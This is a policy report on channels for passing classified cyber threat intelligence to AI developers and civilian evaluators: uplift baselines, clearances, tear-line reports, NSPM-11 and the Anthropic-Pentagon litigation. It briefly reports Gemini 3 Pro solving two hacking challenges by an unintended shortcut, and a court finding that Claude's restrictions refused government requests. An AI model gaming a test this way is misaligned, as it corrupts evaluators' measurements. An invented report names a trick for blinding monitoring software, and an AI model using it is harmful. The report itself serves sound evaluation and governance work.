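# Passing classified cyber threat knowledge to AI developers and civilian evaluators

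## What security agencies know about hacking and what an AI cyber assessment needs

Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, are government bodies whose main work is intelligence or military cyber operations. They break into foreign computer networks and study how other states' hackers do the same, so they learn a good deal about hacking that nobody publishes.

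Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models can use some of this knowledge. A model that writes software well can also help people break into computers, so developers test new models for hacking ability before releasing them. Civilian evaluators, which are bodies outside the security agencies, run their own tests. Some are part of government, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. A cyber assessment is any such test, or an expert's judgment, of a model's ability to hack or help people hack.

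Cyber assessments already draw on threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking whom, how, and why. Most of it comes from security firms and AI companies' own records. Governments hold more. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has argued that this intelligence could help in assessing the risks of advanced models, though it grants that some may be too sensitive to share. Sharing a fact about hacking can reveal how an agency learned it. Suppose an agency discloses that a certain foreign group needs two days to get from a stolen password to a power plant's control room. The group may well conclude that somebody has been reading its files. It will then change its tradecraft, meaning the methods, tools and habits it tries to keep secret, and the agency will lose track of it.

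A cyber assessment can change how a company handles a model before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model crosses OpenAI's critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It also crosses the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies on testing it. Both criteria depend on facts outside the laboratory, such as which systems are truly well defended and which strategies are new. A security agency may know more about either than OpenAI does.

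### From a scenario to a score

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is an attempt by the Forum's members, which are large AI companies, to write down a common method for cyber assessments. It advises companies to start with a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker uses, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for the points where an AI model's help would matter most. The choice of attacker affects the rest of the assessment. A state service that wants to stay hidden inside a power company's network for two years will want different help from a model than a criminal gang that wants a ransom from a hospital within days and can risk being noticed.

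Next the evaluators break the attack into stages. Google uses a list of seven that the defense company Lockheed Martin drew up:

- reconnaissance, or finding out about the target
- weaponization, or making the malicious tool
- delivery, or getting the tool to the victim
- exploitation, or using a flaw to make it run
- installation, or securing a lasting foothold
- command and control, or keeping in touch with the planted software
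- actions on objectives, such as stealing data or shutting down machines

The evaluators then test the model on the stages. They usually use a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model scores if it breaks in and finds the text. Some evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network that is closer to a real organization's. Others give the model to people and measure how much better they do at a hacking task with its help.

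The last step is to compare the model's results with what attackers manage unaided. Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much better, faster or cheaper attackers do with an AI model than without it. If attackers already get through a stage in an afternoon, a model that does it in an hour may change little. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the same parts in its cybersecurity chapter, from threat models through capability tests to testing by independent testers. It also has a part on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless.

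### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) turned threat intelligence into tests on a large scale in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They work at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and could use data that few others have. They analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by actors from over 20 countries. They also used the files of Mandiant, a Google security firm that helps organizations recover from breaches, and a public list of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

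They used this material to pick seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a target with traffic), interception of traffic between two parties, malicious commands inserted into a website's database, hostile code planted in web pages, and "zero-day" attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. If a model makes these attacks cheaper to carry out, the cost of hacking has fallen.

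The researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including the Stuxnet sabotage program, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI tools. The researchers converted the days to money using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19 percent.

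These baselines are public, but they rest on little evidence. The average cost of the final stage, actions on objectives, was $525,000 with SolarWinds in the sample and $16,500 without it, so a single espionage campaign moved the figure more than thirtyfold. For six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it. The experts also guessed at the minimum a sophisticated adversary might need. All the figures are estimates by people at Google, with no input from the attackers.

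Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside testing company. The challenges came from the company's private library, so their answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model was allowed 30 commands per challenge. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. It did best at operational security, the skill of staying hidden, with a 40 percent success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6 percent. Many failures came from simple syntax errors. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability. They also criticized existing assessments for neglecting evasion and persistence, which help an attacker stay in a network undetected after breaking in.

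By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them by a shortcut that the designers had not intended, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model completed none of 13 new challenges that simulate an attack from beginning to end. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early-warning alert threshold but had not reached the corresponding "critical capability level". That level concerns the extra harm attackers could do with the model's help. Capture-the-flag challenges don't measure harm, so Google's experts had to infer it, partly from estimates of what past attacks cost at each stage and how much of each stage AI might automate.

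Models have kept improving faster than the public tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In June 2026, the head of the Frontier Model Forum told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's model Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He warned that many public benchmarks were close to saturation, where models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. He wanted harder tests, tests built on realistic threat models, and more studies of uplift. Once a model solves nearly every puzzle, adding similar ones reveals little, and the open questions are about who the attackers are, what they target and what they can already do.

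### What agencies may hold beyond the public record

Nobody outside the agencies can list what they know. Given their work, they probably have four kinds of knowledge, each of which would be used at a different stage of an assessment.

| What an agency may hold | What the public record offers instead | Part of the assessment it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that nobody has published | Known flaws, and flaws that testers plant | The tasks at the exploitation stage |
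| The time and money real attackers spend on each stage | Estimates by experts, and reconstructions after a breach | The baseline, and with it the uplift |
| Techniques that defenders fail to detect | Intrusions that somebody caught | The simulated defenses, and the tests of staying hidden |
| Adversaries' plans | Past incidents | The choice of attacker and target, and the weight of each scenario |

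An unpublished vulnerability makes an excellent test item because a model can't have memorized a description of it and must find the flaw itself. But an agency that keeps such a flaw secret, perhaps to use it, has a strong reason to keep it off a developer's servers, because the flaw loses most of its value once the software's maker repairs it.

Knowledge of undetected intrusions would correct a bias that more commercial data can't remove. Google's evidence on AI misuse came from watching how known hacking groups used Gemini, and Mandiant's came from breaches, its clients' networks and its own research on attackers. A group that didn't use Gemini and that Mandiant never observed would appear in neither. An agency with access to that group's computers could see intrusions that the victims never noticed, and could tell evaluators whether their simulated defenses catch things that real ones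 miss or miss things that real ones catch.

Knowing what attackers plan to do helps evaluators decide what to test first. A basket of tests built from past incidents gives heavy weight to whatever attackers did last year. If an agency has learned that a foreign service is preparing to attack water utilities, an evaluator should include a water utility in the next cyber range, and needs to know only the sector to do so. However, attackers change their plans, and agencies misread them.

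### One number that corrects a test

Attackers' time and cost are probably the easiest of the four to pass on, because an agency can reduce them to a figure. The example that follows is invented. A developer wants to know how much its model speeds up one stage of an attack, and measures uplift like this:

uplift = hours of work without AI ÷ hours of work with AI

Public sources suggest that attackers need 100 hours for the stage. In the developer's test, people using the model need 40, so the uplift is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. However, a security agency has watched the attackers who matter most and knows they need only 50 hours. With that baseline, the uplift is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25.

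Suppose the developer's rule is to add safeguards once uplift reaches 2. The agency's figure then changes the decision without the agency naming any group, victim, tool or source. The figure can be approximate, since any baseline between 40 and 60 hours gives an uplift between 1 and 1.5, well below 2. The correction can also raise the estimate. If the real baseline were 200 hours, the uplift would be 5, and a model that had looked moderately helpful to attackers would look very helpful.

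The calculation is correct only if the 40 hours stay fixed, and they may not. If real attackers are twice as fast as the public believes because they have better tools, those tools might also make them twice as fast when they use the model. They would then need 20 hours, and the uplift would be 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 again. To use the agency's number properly, the developer has to know something about why the attackers are fast, or run the test with people who are equally fast. Asking for either moves the discussion closer to the methods the agency wants to protect.

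How much a model helps an attacker also depends on each stage's share of the attack's total cost. If weaponization accounts for 36 percent, the average in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, a model that halves the cost of that stage saves the attacker 18 percent overall. For a group that reuses old tools, weaponization might account for only 10 percent, and the same model would save 5 percent. If an agency knew of such a group, sharing that 10 percent figure would be enough to show evaluators that they had been testing the wrong stage for this attacker.

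A number can still do harm after an agency sanitizes it by removing whatever points to its source. If the agency gave a figure of 47 hours for one stage of an attack on one make of control system, the group concerned would know that somebody had timed it. Rounding the figure helps but makes it less precise. The developer cannot check the figure, so any mistake or slant in it affects the result.

### Who may see a secret

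In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classification. Officials classify information at one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into a listed category. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, military operations, information from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, so all four kinds of knowledge in the table could qualify.

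A person may have access to classified information on three conditions:

1. An agency head, or someone the agency head has chosen, has found the person eligible.
2. The person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement.
3. The person has a need to know the information.

People usually call the finding of eligibility a clearance. For government employees, it is based on a background investigation under a separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*. A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it can hold classified information. A developer may therefore employ several people with Top Secret clearances but have nowhere on its premises where they can read a secret report.

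A security clearance does not by itself give someone access to classified information. The person must also have a need to know, a condition that outsiders tend to overlook. Under Executive Order 13526, an executive branch official must determine that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function." A company's test of its own product is not obviously a governmental function, so an agency official has to decide that the test assists in one, and the agency can later reverse that decision.

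The rules on paraphrase matter just as much for testing, because anyone who restates classified information must carry the original markings over to the new document. A test task that reproduces a secret technique is therefore secret too, and a detailed account of how a model performed on it quite possibly is as well. This is one reason an agency might prefer to run a secret benchmark itself. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts do not. They may approve the release of one rounded number about one stage, but probably not a table with all seven stages for each of ten hacking groups.

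The order permits some sharing. Officials who classify information are to prepare a version at the lowest possible level, or an unclassified one, whenever practicable. Tear-line reports, which are versions of classified reports written for wider release, fit that instruction. An agency that receives another's classified information may generally pass it to other agencies, and to private companies in the nation's critical infrastructure, if the recipients meet the three conditions and the originating agency has not required its consent. It is unclear from the order whether an AI developer counts as such a company. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A routine pre-release test is very unlikely to qualify.

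Waiting for declassification does not help either, because developers replace their models within months. An official who cannot set an earlier date marks the information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 years if it is sensitive enough.

### Five questions about any way of sharing

Governments and companies have tried or proposed a number of ways to work within these rules. They differ on five points.

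1. What content gets through? An agency may hand over a general warning, a single number, a working technique or a finished test. The Top Secret stamp on a briefing is no guide to how much a listener learns from it.
2. Who may receive it? The recipient may be one employee, a whole company, all the leading developers or a civilian evaluator. Knowledge that reaches one cleared engineer who may not repeat it to the colleagues who write the tests has not gone far.
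3. Can it change a test? Much of what agencies share helps a company defend its own network, which is valuable but a different matter. To change an assessment, the information has to alter the attacker, the tasks, the simulated defenses or the baseline.
4. Can anyone publish the result and check it? Rodriguez and colleagues named their thirteen attacks and explained how they priced them, so a critic can argue that SolarWinds distorts the average. With a secret baseline the critic sees only the verdict.
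5. Who gains oversight authority? That is the power, legal or practical, to set thresholds for AI models, demand tests or delay a release. An agency can acquire some of it without any new law. In the invented example, the developer's own rule called for safeguards at an uplift of 2, and the agency's 50 hours decided that there would be none.

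## Employees with security clearances at AI companies

The simplest way to use classified information in a cyber assessment is to let an employee who works on the assessment read it. The employee needs a clearance, the company usually does too, and the government can withhold either.

### Six steps to a secret

Most companies go through the National Industrial Security Program, the system under which American contractors handle classified information. Its rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A typical case has six steps:

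1. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. A company cannot apply for itself, and the sponsor normally wants its help with classified work.
2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon body, vets the company for a facility clearance. It looks for foreign ownership and influence. The company's senior executive and its security officers need clearances of their own.
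3. Government investigators look into the employee's life.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, which remains in force after the employee leaves the company.
5. The employee reads the material in a secure room. The most sensitive intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which the government must approve.
6. An official decides that the employee needs to know this particular secret.

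Commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says a security clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Investigators also take fingerprints and may require a polygraph test, and a false answer can have legal consequences.

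Vetting an AI company can take longer than a model stays current. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's wait may not be typical.

If a company has no classified contract, the Department of Homeland Security can still sponsor clearances for its employees, but only for those who protect privately owned critical infrastructure. Such a clearance covers only the employee and does not authorize the company to store classified material at its offices, so the employee normally reads it on government premises. It is unclear whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure, both for this purpose and under the general rules on classification.

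### What the companies have and what they want

More is public about Anthropic than about its rivals because Anthropic went to court. US intelligence and defense agencies have used its model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Google has longer experience with such work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, that Google already handles classified data and that newer AI companies may lack the infrastructure to do so.

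The evidence about OpenAI is indirect. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Such work usually requires some cleared staff, but the engineers who install models on military networks may never meet the people who test models for hacking ability. None of the three companies appears to publish how many cleared employees it has or which teams they work in.

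In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Mitch and colleagues report that Anthropic asked for faster clearances for people in the AI industry, and they cite OpenAI's submission on the same point. Anthropic also wanted classified and unclassified channels for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies."

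Much of this demand is for help with the companies' own defenses. The companies fear that foreign states will steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gekker and colleagues drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security. They ranked adapting government background checks for AI staff tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations.

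An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, much of which companies can get themselves, and too little information that could guide executives' decisions. Evaluators could make the same complaint, because tactical data, such as the internet address a hacker used last week, will not change their tests.

### One secret inside a company

In a hypothetical case, an agency has learned that a foreign service can hide from a popular brand of monitoring software using an unpublished method. An engineer with a clearance, who helps test models at an AI company, reads about the method in a secure room. The company's simulated network uses the same software, and its evaluators count an attack as a failure whenever the software raises an alarm. The engineer now knows that the test understates the danger from this service, because its hackers would not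 have set off the alarm.

A cleared employee who learns about a classified attack method can't tell the colleagues who wrote the company's test. She can't describe the method in the published safety report or build it into the test's simulated network, which runs on ordinary servers. She also can't ask the company's model about it, because that would put the secret on a computer that isn't approved to hold it. Cleared staff at an outside testing company would face the same restrictions. Mitch and colleagues conclude that clearances allow deeper collaboration but limit who else in the company can learn what was shared.

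She can still influence three decisions.

An employee with a security clearance can argue for more tests of whether a model can avoid detection, provided she has a public reason. She can cite the published criticism by Rodriguez and colleagues that assessments neglect evasion. If a test is based on a more unusual secret, she might not find a public reason for it.

She can also press for a lower threshold. If the company adds safeguards once a model avoids the alarm in half of its attempts, she could propose adding them at a fifth. Her colleagues could not judge whether a fifth is right, so they would have to trust her or find their own grounds for the change.

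The third option, in which the cleared employee asks the company to test the model again before releasing it, reveals the least classified information. Her colleagues learn only whether she thinks the model needs more testing, and if she is wrong, the company loses a few days.

All three work better when the secret is alarming, because extra tests and lower thresholds need little justification. A secret that makes a model look safer is much harder to use, because the company would have to explain why it had dropped a safeguard, and the cleared employee could not give the reason. A company that relies on cleared employees will therefore tend to act only on the alarming secrets. In the earlier example of the 50-hour baseline, a cleared employee could have done little until the agency agreed to release the number.

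Clearing more people helps because, if the engineer and the executive who approves releases both have access, they can discuss the method in the secure room and tell everybody else only what they have decided. But the timing of a decision can also reveal information. If the engineer demands new evasion tests the morning after a briefing, her colleagues will guess what the briefing was about. A cautious agency might ask her to check such proposals with it first, which would give it a say in the company's test plan.

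### Employees who are not US citizens

AI companies recruit worldwide, but only U.S. citizens are eligible for security clearances. The executive order *Access to Classified Information* lets an agency with a compelling reason give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their home country. A British researcher might qualify, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not.

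Rules on citizenship, clearances and need-to-know can together exclude most of a team. Suppose twelve people write a company's hacking tests. Seven are US citizens, four of those seven have clearances, and the agency decides that two of those four need to know. The other ten will work on tests without knowing why the priorities changed. If the head of the team is among the ten, a subordinate will know more than the person who signs off on the results. Google DeepMind faces a further difficulty because its headquarters are in London. Its British staff would get clearances from their own government and could receive American secrets only with American permission.

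The government has also restricted the use of AI models by citizenship. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026). That order covered access to a company's product, not to government secrets, but companies with international staff have reason to worry about both kinds of restriction.

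Vetting could cover more people than clearances do. Gekker and colleagues suggest investigations that borrow parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, but don't grant a clearance. These would help a company decide whom to trust with its own secrets, but wouldn't entitle anyone to see classified information.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's June 5, 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), sets out what security agencies should offer AI companies and when they should cut those companies off.

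In section 4(c) he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, or until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft, including distillation, or training a copycat model on another model's answers. That purpose does not include testing what models can do in a cyberattack, but some of the knowledge would carry over, because a developer that learns how a foreign service tried to enter its servers also learns something about how that service works.

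Joint exercises may teach a company more than reports do. Some government red teams use classified intelligence to imitate state hackers, and Mitch and colleagues point out that they can do this while protecting their sources. The company sees how well its defenses hold up without reading the intelligence itself. However, these exercises test the company's network, and it would need a separate arrangement to test its model with the same techniques.

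Section 5(b) directs officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help federal agencies when needed. An expert from an AI company could then work on a problem inside an agency without having to take classified information out. Trump did not specify who would clear the reservists or how the government would handle their conflicts of interest.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires it, and Trump listed threat intelligence sharing among the purposes. They must report each waiver to two White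 House advisers within 30 days.

Intelligence sharing with a company that has fallen out of favor could therefore come to depend on an exception that expires every year. Losing its contracts could also remove the government's reason for sponsoring its facility clearance. The company would have no remedy under the memorandum, which creates no legally enforceable rights.

How much this matters depends on how the company uses the classified information. It can manage without its cleared employees if they only reorder tests. But if it sets its release threshold by an agency's figure, it must either keep using that figure as it ages or return to public estimates that it has reason to think are wrong.

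*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum, which differ mainly in emphasis. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government depends on technology it cannot build and is looking for leverage over the companies that can. He lists contracts and threat intelligence among the incentives, with contract termination as the fallback. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that the country gains from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

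### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Both of them had Anthropic in mind. Its contract terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance while such limits were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

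That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits.

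Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Agencies began to comply the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

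The government has a serious case, because a military that relies on a model in wartime needs to know that it will work, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed one of the designations, found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. On September 25 it held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. In the court's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions on AI regulation. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon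 may choose its contractors.

A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public and denied the company a fair process beforehand. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. One of the refusals the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

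The two rulings concern different statutes. The California court applied a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person." An American company with firm views fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary." But the wording cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the courts also differed on whether the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process.

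The dispute is indirect evidence about intelligence sharing. In the California court's account, Hegseth's ultimatum concerned contracts, business partners and compulsion, and nobody threatened to stop a briefing or revoke a clearance. But the two limits rested partly on Anthropic's own judgment of what its model could safely do, and the government used its power as a customer to try to change the company's position. It could use the same power to try to change a cyber threshold. The Top Secret clearance did not protect Anthropic, even though the same department had granted it after a year and a half of scrutiny.

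The government's leverage did not give it control over Anthropic, however. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers were outside government, although Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. A smaller company with one large defense contract might have given in. The government also wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities. In April, weeks after the designation, the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it. An agency that needs a company's best model has a reason to keep talking to the company despite the Pentagon's designation.

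Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, called the supply risk designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The full court has overturned decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) argues from that record that it will probably take this one too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

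## One-way briefings and declassified warnings

Agencies can also share threat information with companies without giving anyone a lasting clearance. An official can hold a closed briefing, usually for executives, and may let them hear a specific piece of classified information if they promise never to repeat it. The agency can also send a tear-line report, a version of a classified report that leaves out whatever would expose the source.

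### How officials write a tear-line report

The term "tearline" comes from paper reports. Officials put the secret version at the top of the page and a less sensitive version below a line, so that they could tear off the bottom and pass it on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the current rules in September 2012 as Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*.

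A tear-line must give the substance of the secret report and be consistent with its facts and judgments. Agencies may leave out anything that identifies a source, along with counterintelligence, covert action and material from sensitive foreign partners. They may also leave out sensitive compartmented information, a specially restricted category that includes much of what the NSA intercepts.

Suppose the NSA holds this report, which is invented:

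> Intercepted messages between two officers of a foreign military hacking unit show that the unit broke into an Ohio water company on March 3 with a stolen password. The officers needed 50 hours of work to get from the office network to the pump controls. They kept the company's monitoring software from detecting them by loading an outdated driver that the software accepts. They plan to enter three more water companies in June. An allied service with a source in the unit confirms this.

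A tear-line for water companies might read:

> State-sponsored hackers have used a stolen password to break into a US water company and may try to enter others. They can interfere with monitoring software. Water companies should require a second proof of identity at login and check that their monitoring software is working. The source is potentially credible.

| Secret report | Tear-line | What a test designer would miss |
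|---|---|---|
| 50 hours from office network to pump controls | Nothing | The baseline for measuring uplift |
| An outdated driver blinds the monitoring software | Hackers "can interfere" with it | A way to make the simulated defenses realistic |
| Three more companies, in June | Hackers "may try" others | How urgent the scenario is |
| A military unit | "State-sponsored hackers" | The attacker's skill, patience and goals |

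An evaluator who received only the tear-line could still add a water company to a cyber range and start the attack from a stolen password, but would have to base the rest of the test on public estimates.

The tear-line leaves out the 50-hour figure partly because water companies don't need it. An evaluator would want a different extract, which the directive allows. A request must state who will receive the tear-line and how they will use it, and the requester may propose wording. An evaluator could propose: "A capable state group needs 40 to 60 hours of work to get from an office network to industrial controls." That sentence would give the evaluator a baseline, and the hackers would find it harder to recognize themselves because it omits the unit, the victim, the date and the trick with the driver.

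But the procedure is for requests between intelligence agencies. AI companies and CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, are not intelligence agencies, so they would probably need one to ask on their behalf. They would also have to suspect that a relevant report existed.

The deadlines are short enough for a pre-release test. Agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven days and requests involving an imminent threat within 24 hours. An agency may refuse a request, but it must justify the refusal. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and agency heads can take a dispute to the director of national intelligence.

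Some reports need a tear-line even if nobody requests one, including threat reports marked ORCON, which means that the agency that wrote them controls who else may see them. But the rule exempts finished analyses that combine several kinds of intelligence. A comparison of how long ten hacking groups take over each stage of an attack would probably appear in such an analysis, so evaluators would have to make a special request for the most useful material.

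Agencies must also issue an unclassified tear-line with any unevaluated threat report that identifies an American target or a method of attack. They label the source "undetermined" or "potentially credible," and must tell recipients if they later revise that assessment. The two labels indicate only roughly how wrong a number might be, but an evaluator who learned that a source had lost credibility could at least rerun the calculation.

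### A secret for one day

A briefing can contain more than a tear-line because the agency chooses who is in the room. Officials may "read in" a guest, giving them access to a particular secret after they sign a nondisclosure agreement. If the read-in is temporary, access ends after the meeting or project, but the guest is still bound by the agreement.

The best-known American example is the Enduring Security Framework, a working group in which the NSA and other agencies meet companies. *The Enduring Security Framework* (2024), an official booklet, dates the group's founding to 2009, while GBH's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012), an NPR story, puts it at the end of 2008. Two or three times a year, the chief executives of large technology and defense companies came to Washington for classified briefings, for which they received special one-day top-secret clearances.

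The officials told them about some of the cyberweapons that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command had built for use against other countries, which officials seldom discuss. General Keith Alexander, who led both organizations, explained the reasoning to a Senate committee, saying that if Americans could do such things, other clever people could do them to America. An evaluator would find the same information useful because it shows what the best-equipped attackers can do without help from an AI model.

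The guests were chief executives, who do not write tests, and the organizers hoped they would order security fixes. "We scare the bejeezus out of them," one government participant told NPR. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer at Mandiant, knew a chief executive for whom a talk with Alexander had been "a life-changing experience," though he thought the man should have known about the threats already. Fear can get a budget approved, but it doesn't give an engineer any details to put in a simulated network. An executive whose clearance expired that evening also can't go back a month later with the engineer's questions.

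### The plot to destroy computers

The framework's most famous warning was about the BIOS, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. If an attacker replaces it with faulty code, the computer may never start again. There are two accounts of the warning.

In the 2012 version, officials told a group of chief executives in the spring of 2010, "We can turn your computer into a brick." Several sources told NPR that the warning came from research into a design flaw in American computers. An adversary could conceivably have used an update to the firmware, the low-level software that includes the BIOS, to make a machine useless. Manufacturers already knew of the flaw but hadn't realized that an attacker could use it to destroy a computer. They reconfigured their machines, and nobody suffered damage.

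The NSA gave the more dramatic account on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in December 2013. Debora Plunkett, its head of cyber defense, said an analyst had seen that a foreign state intended to build and use such a weapon, disguised as a software update. She said it could "literally take down the U.S. economy" and that the NSA believed it would have worked. The NSA did not name the country, but CBS said experts briefed on the operation had identified it as China. According to The Register's *NSA alleges 'BIOS plot to destroy PCs'* (2013), an unnamed computer maker had asked for help against the plan.

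The two versions may describe the same events, but in the first, American researchers found that an attack was possible, while in the second, a foreign government intended to carry it out. Both could be true, or the story may have been exaggerated in the retelling. NSA officials also had a reason to want a success story that month, because they had gone on the program to defend the surveillance that the agency's former contractor Edward Snowden had exposed.

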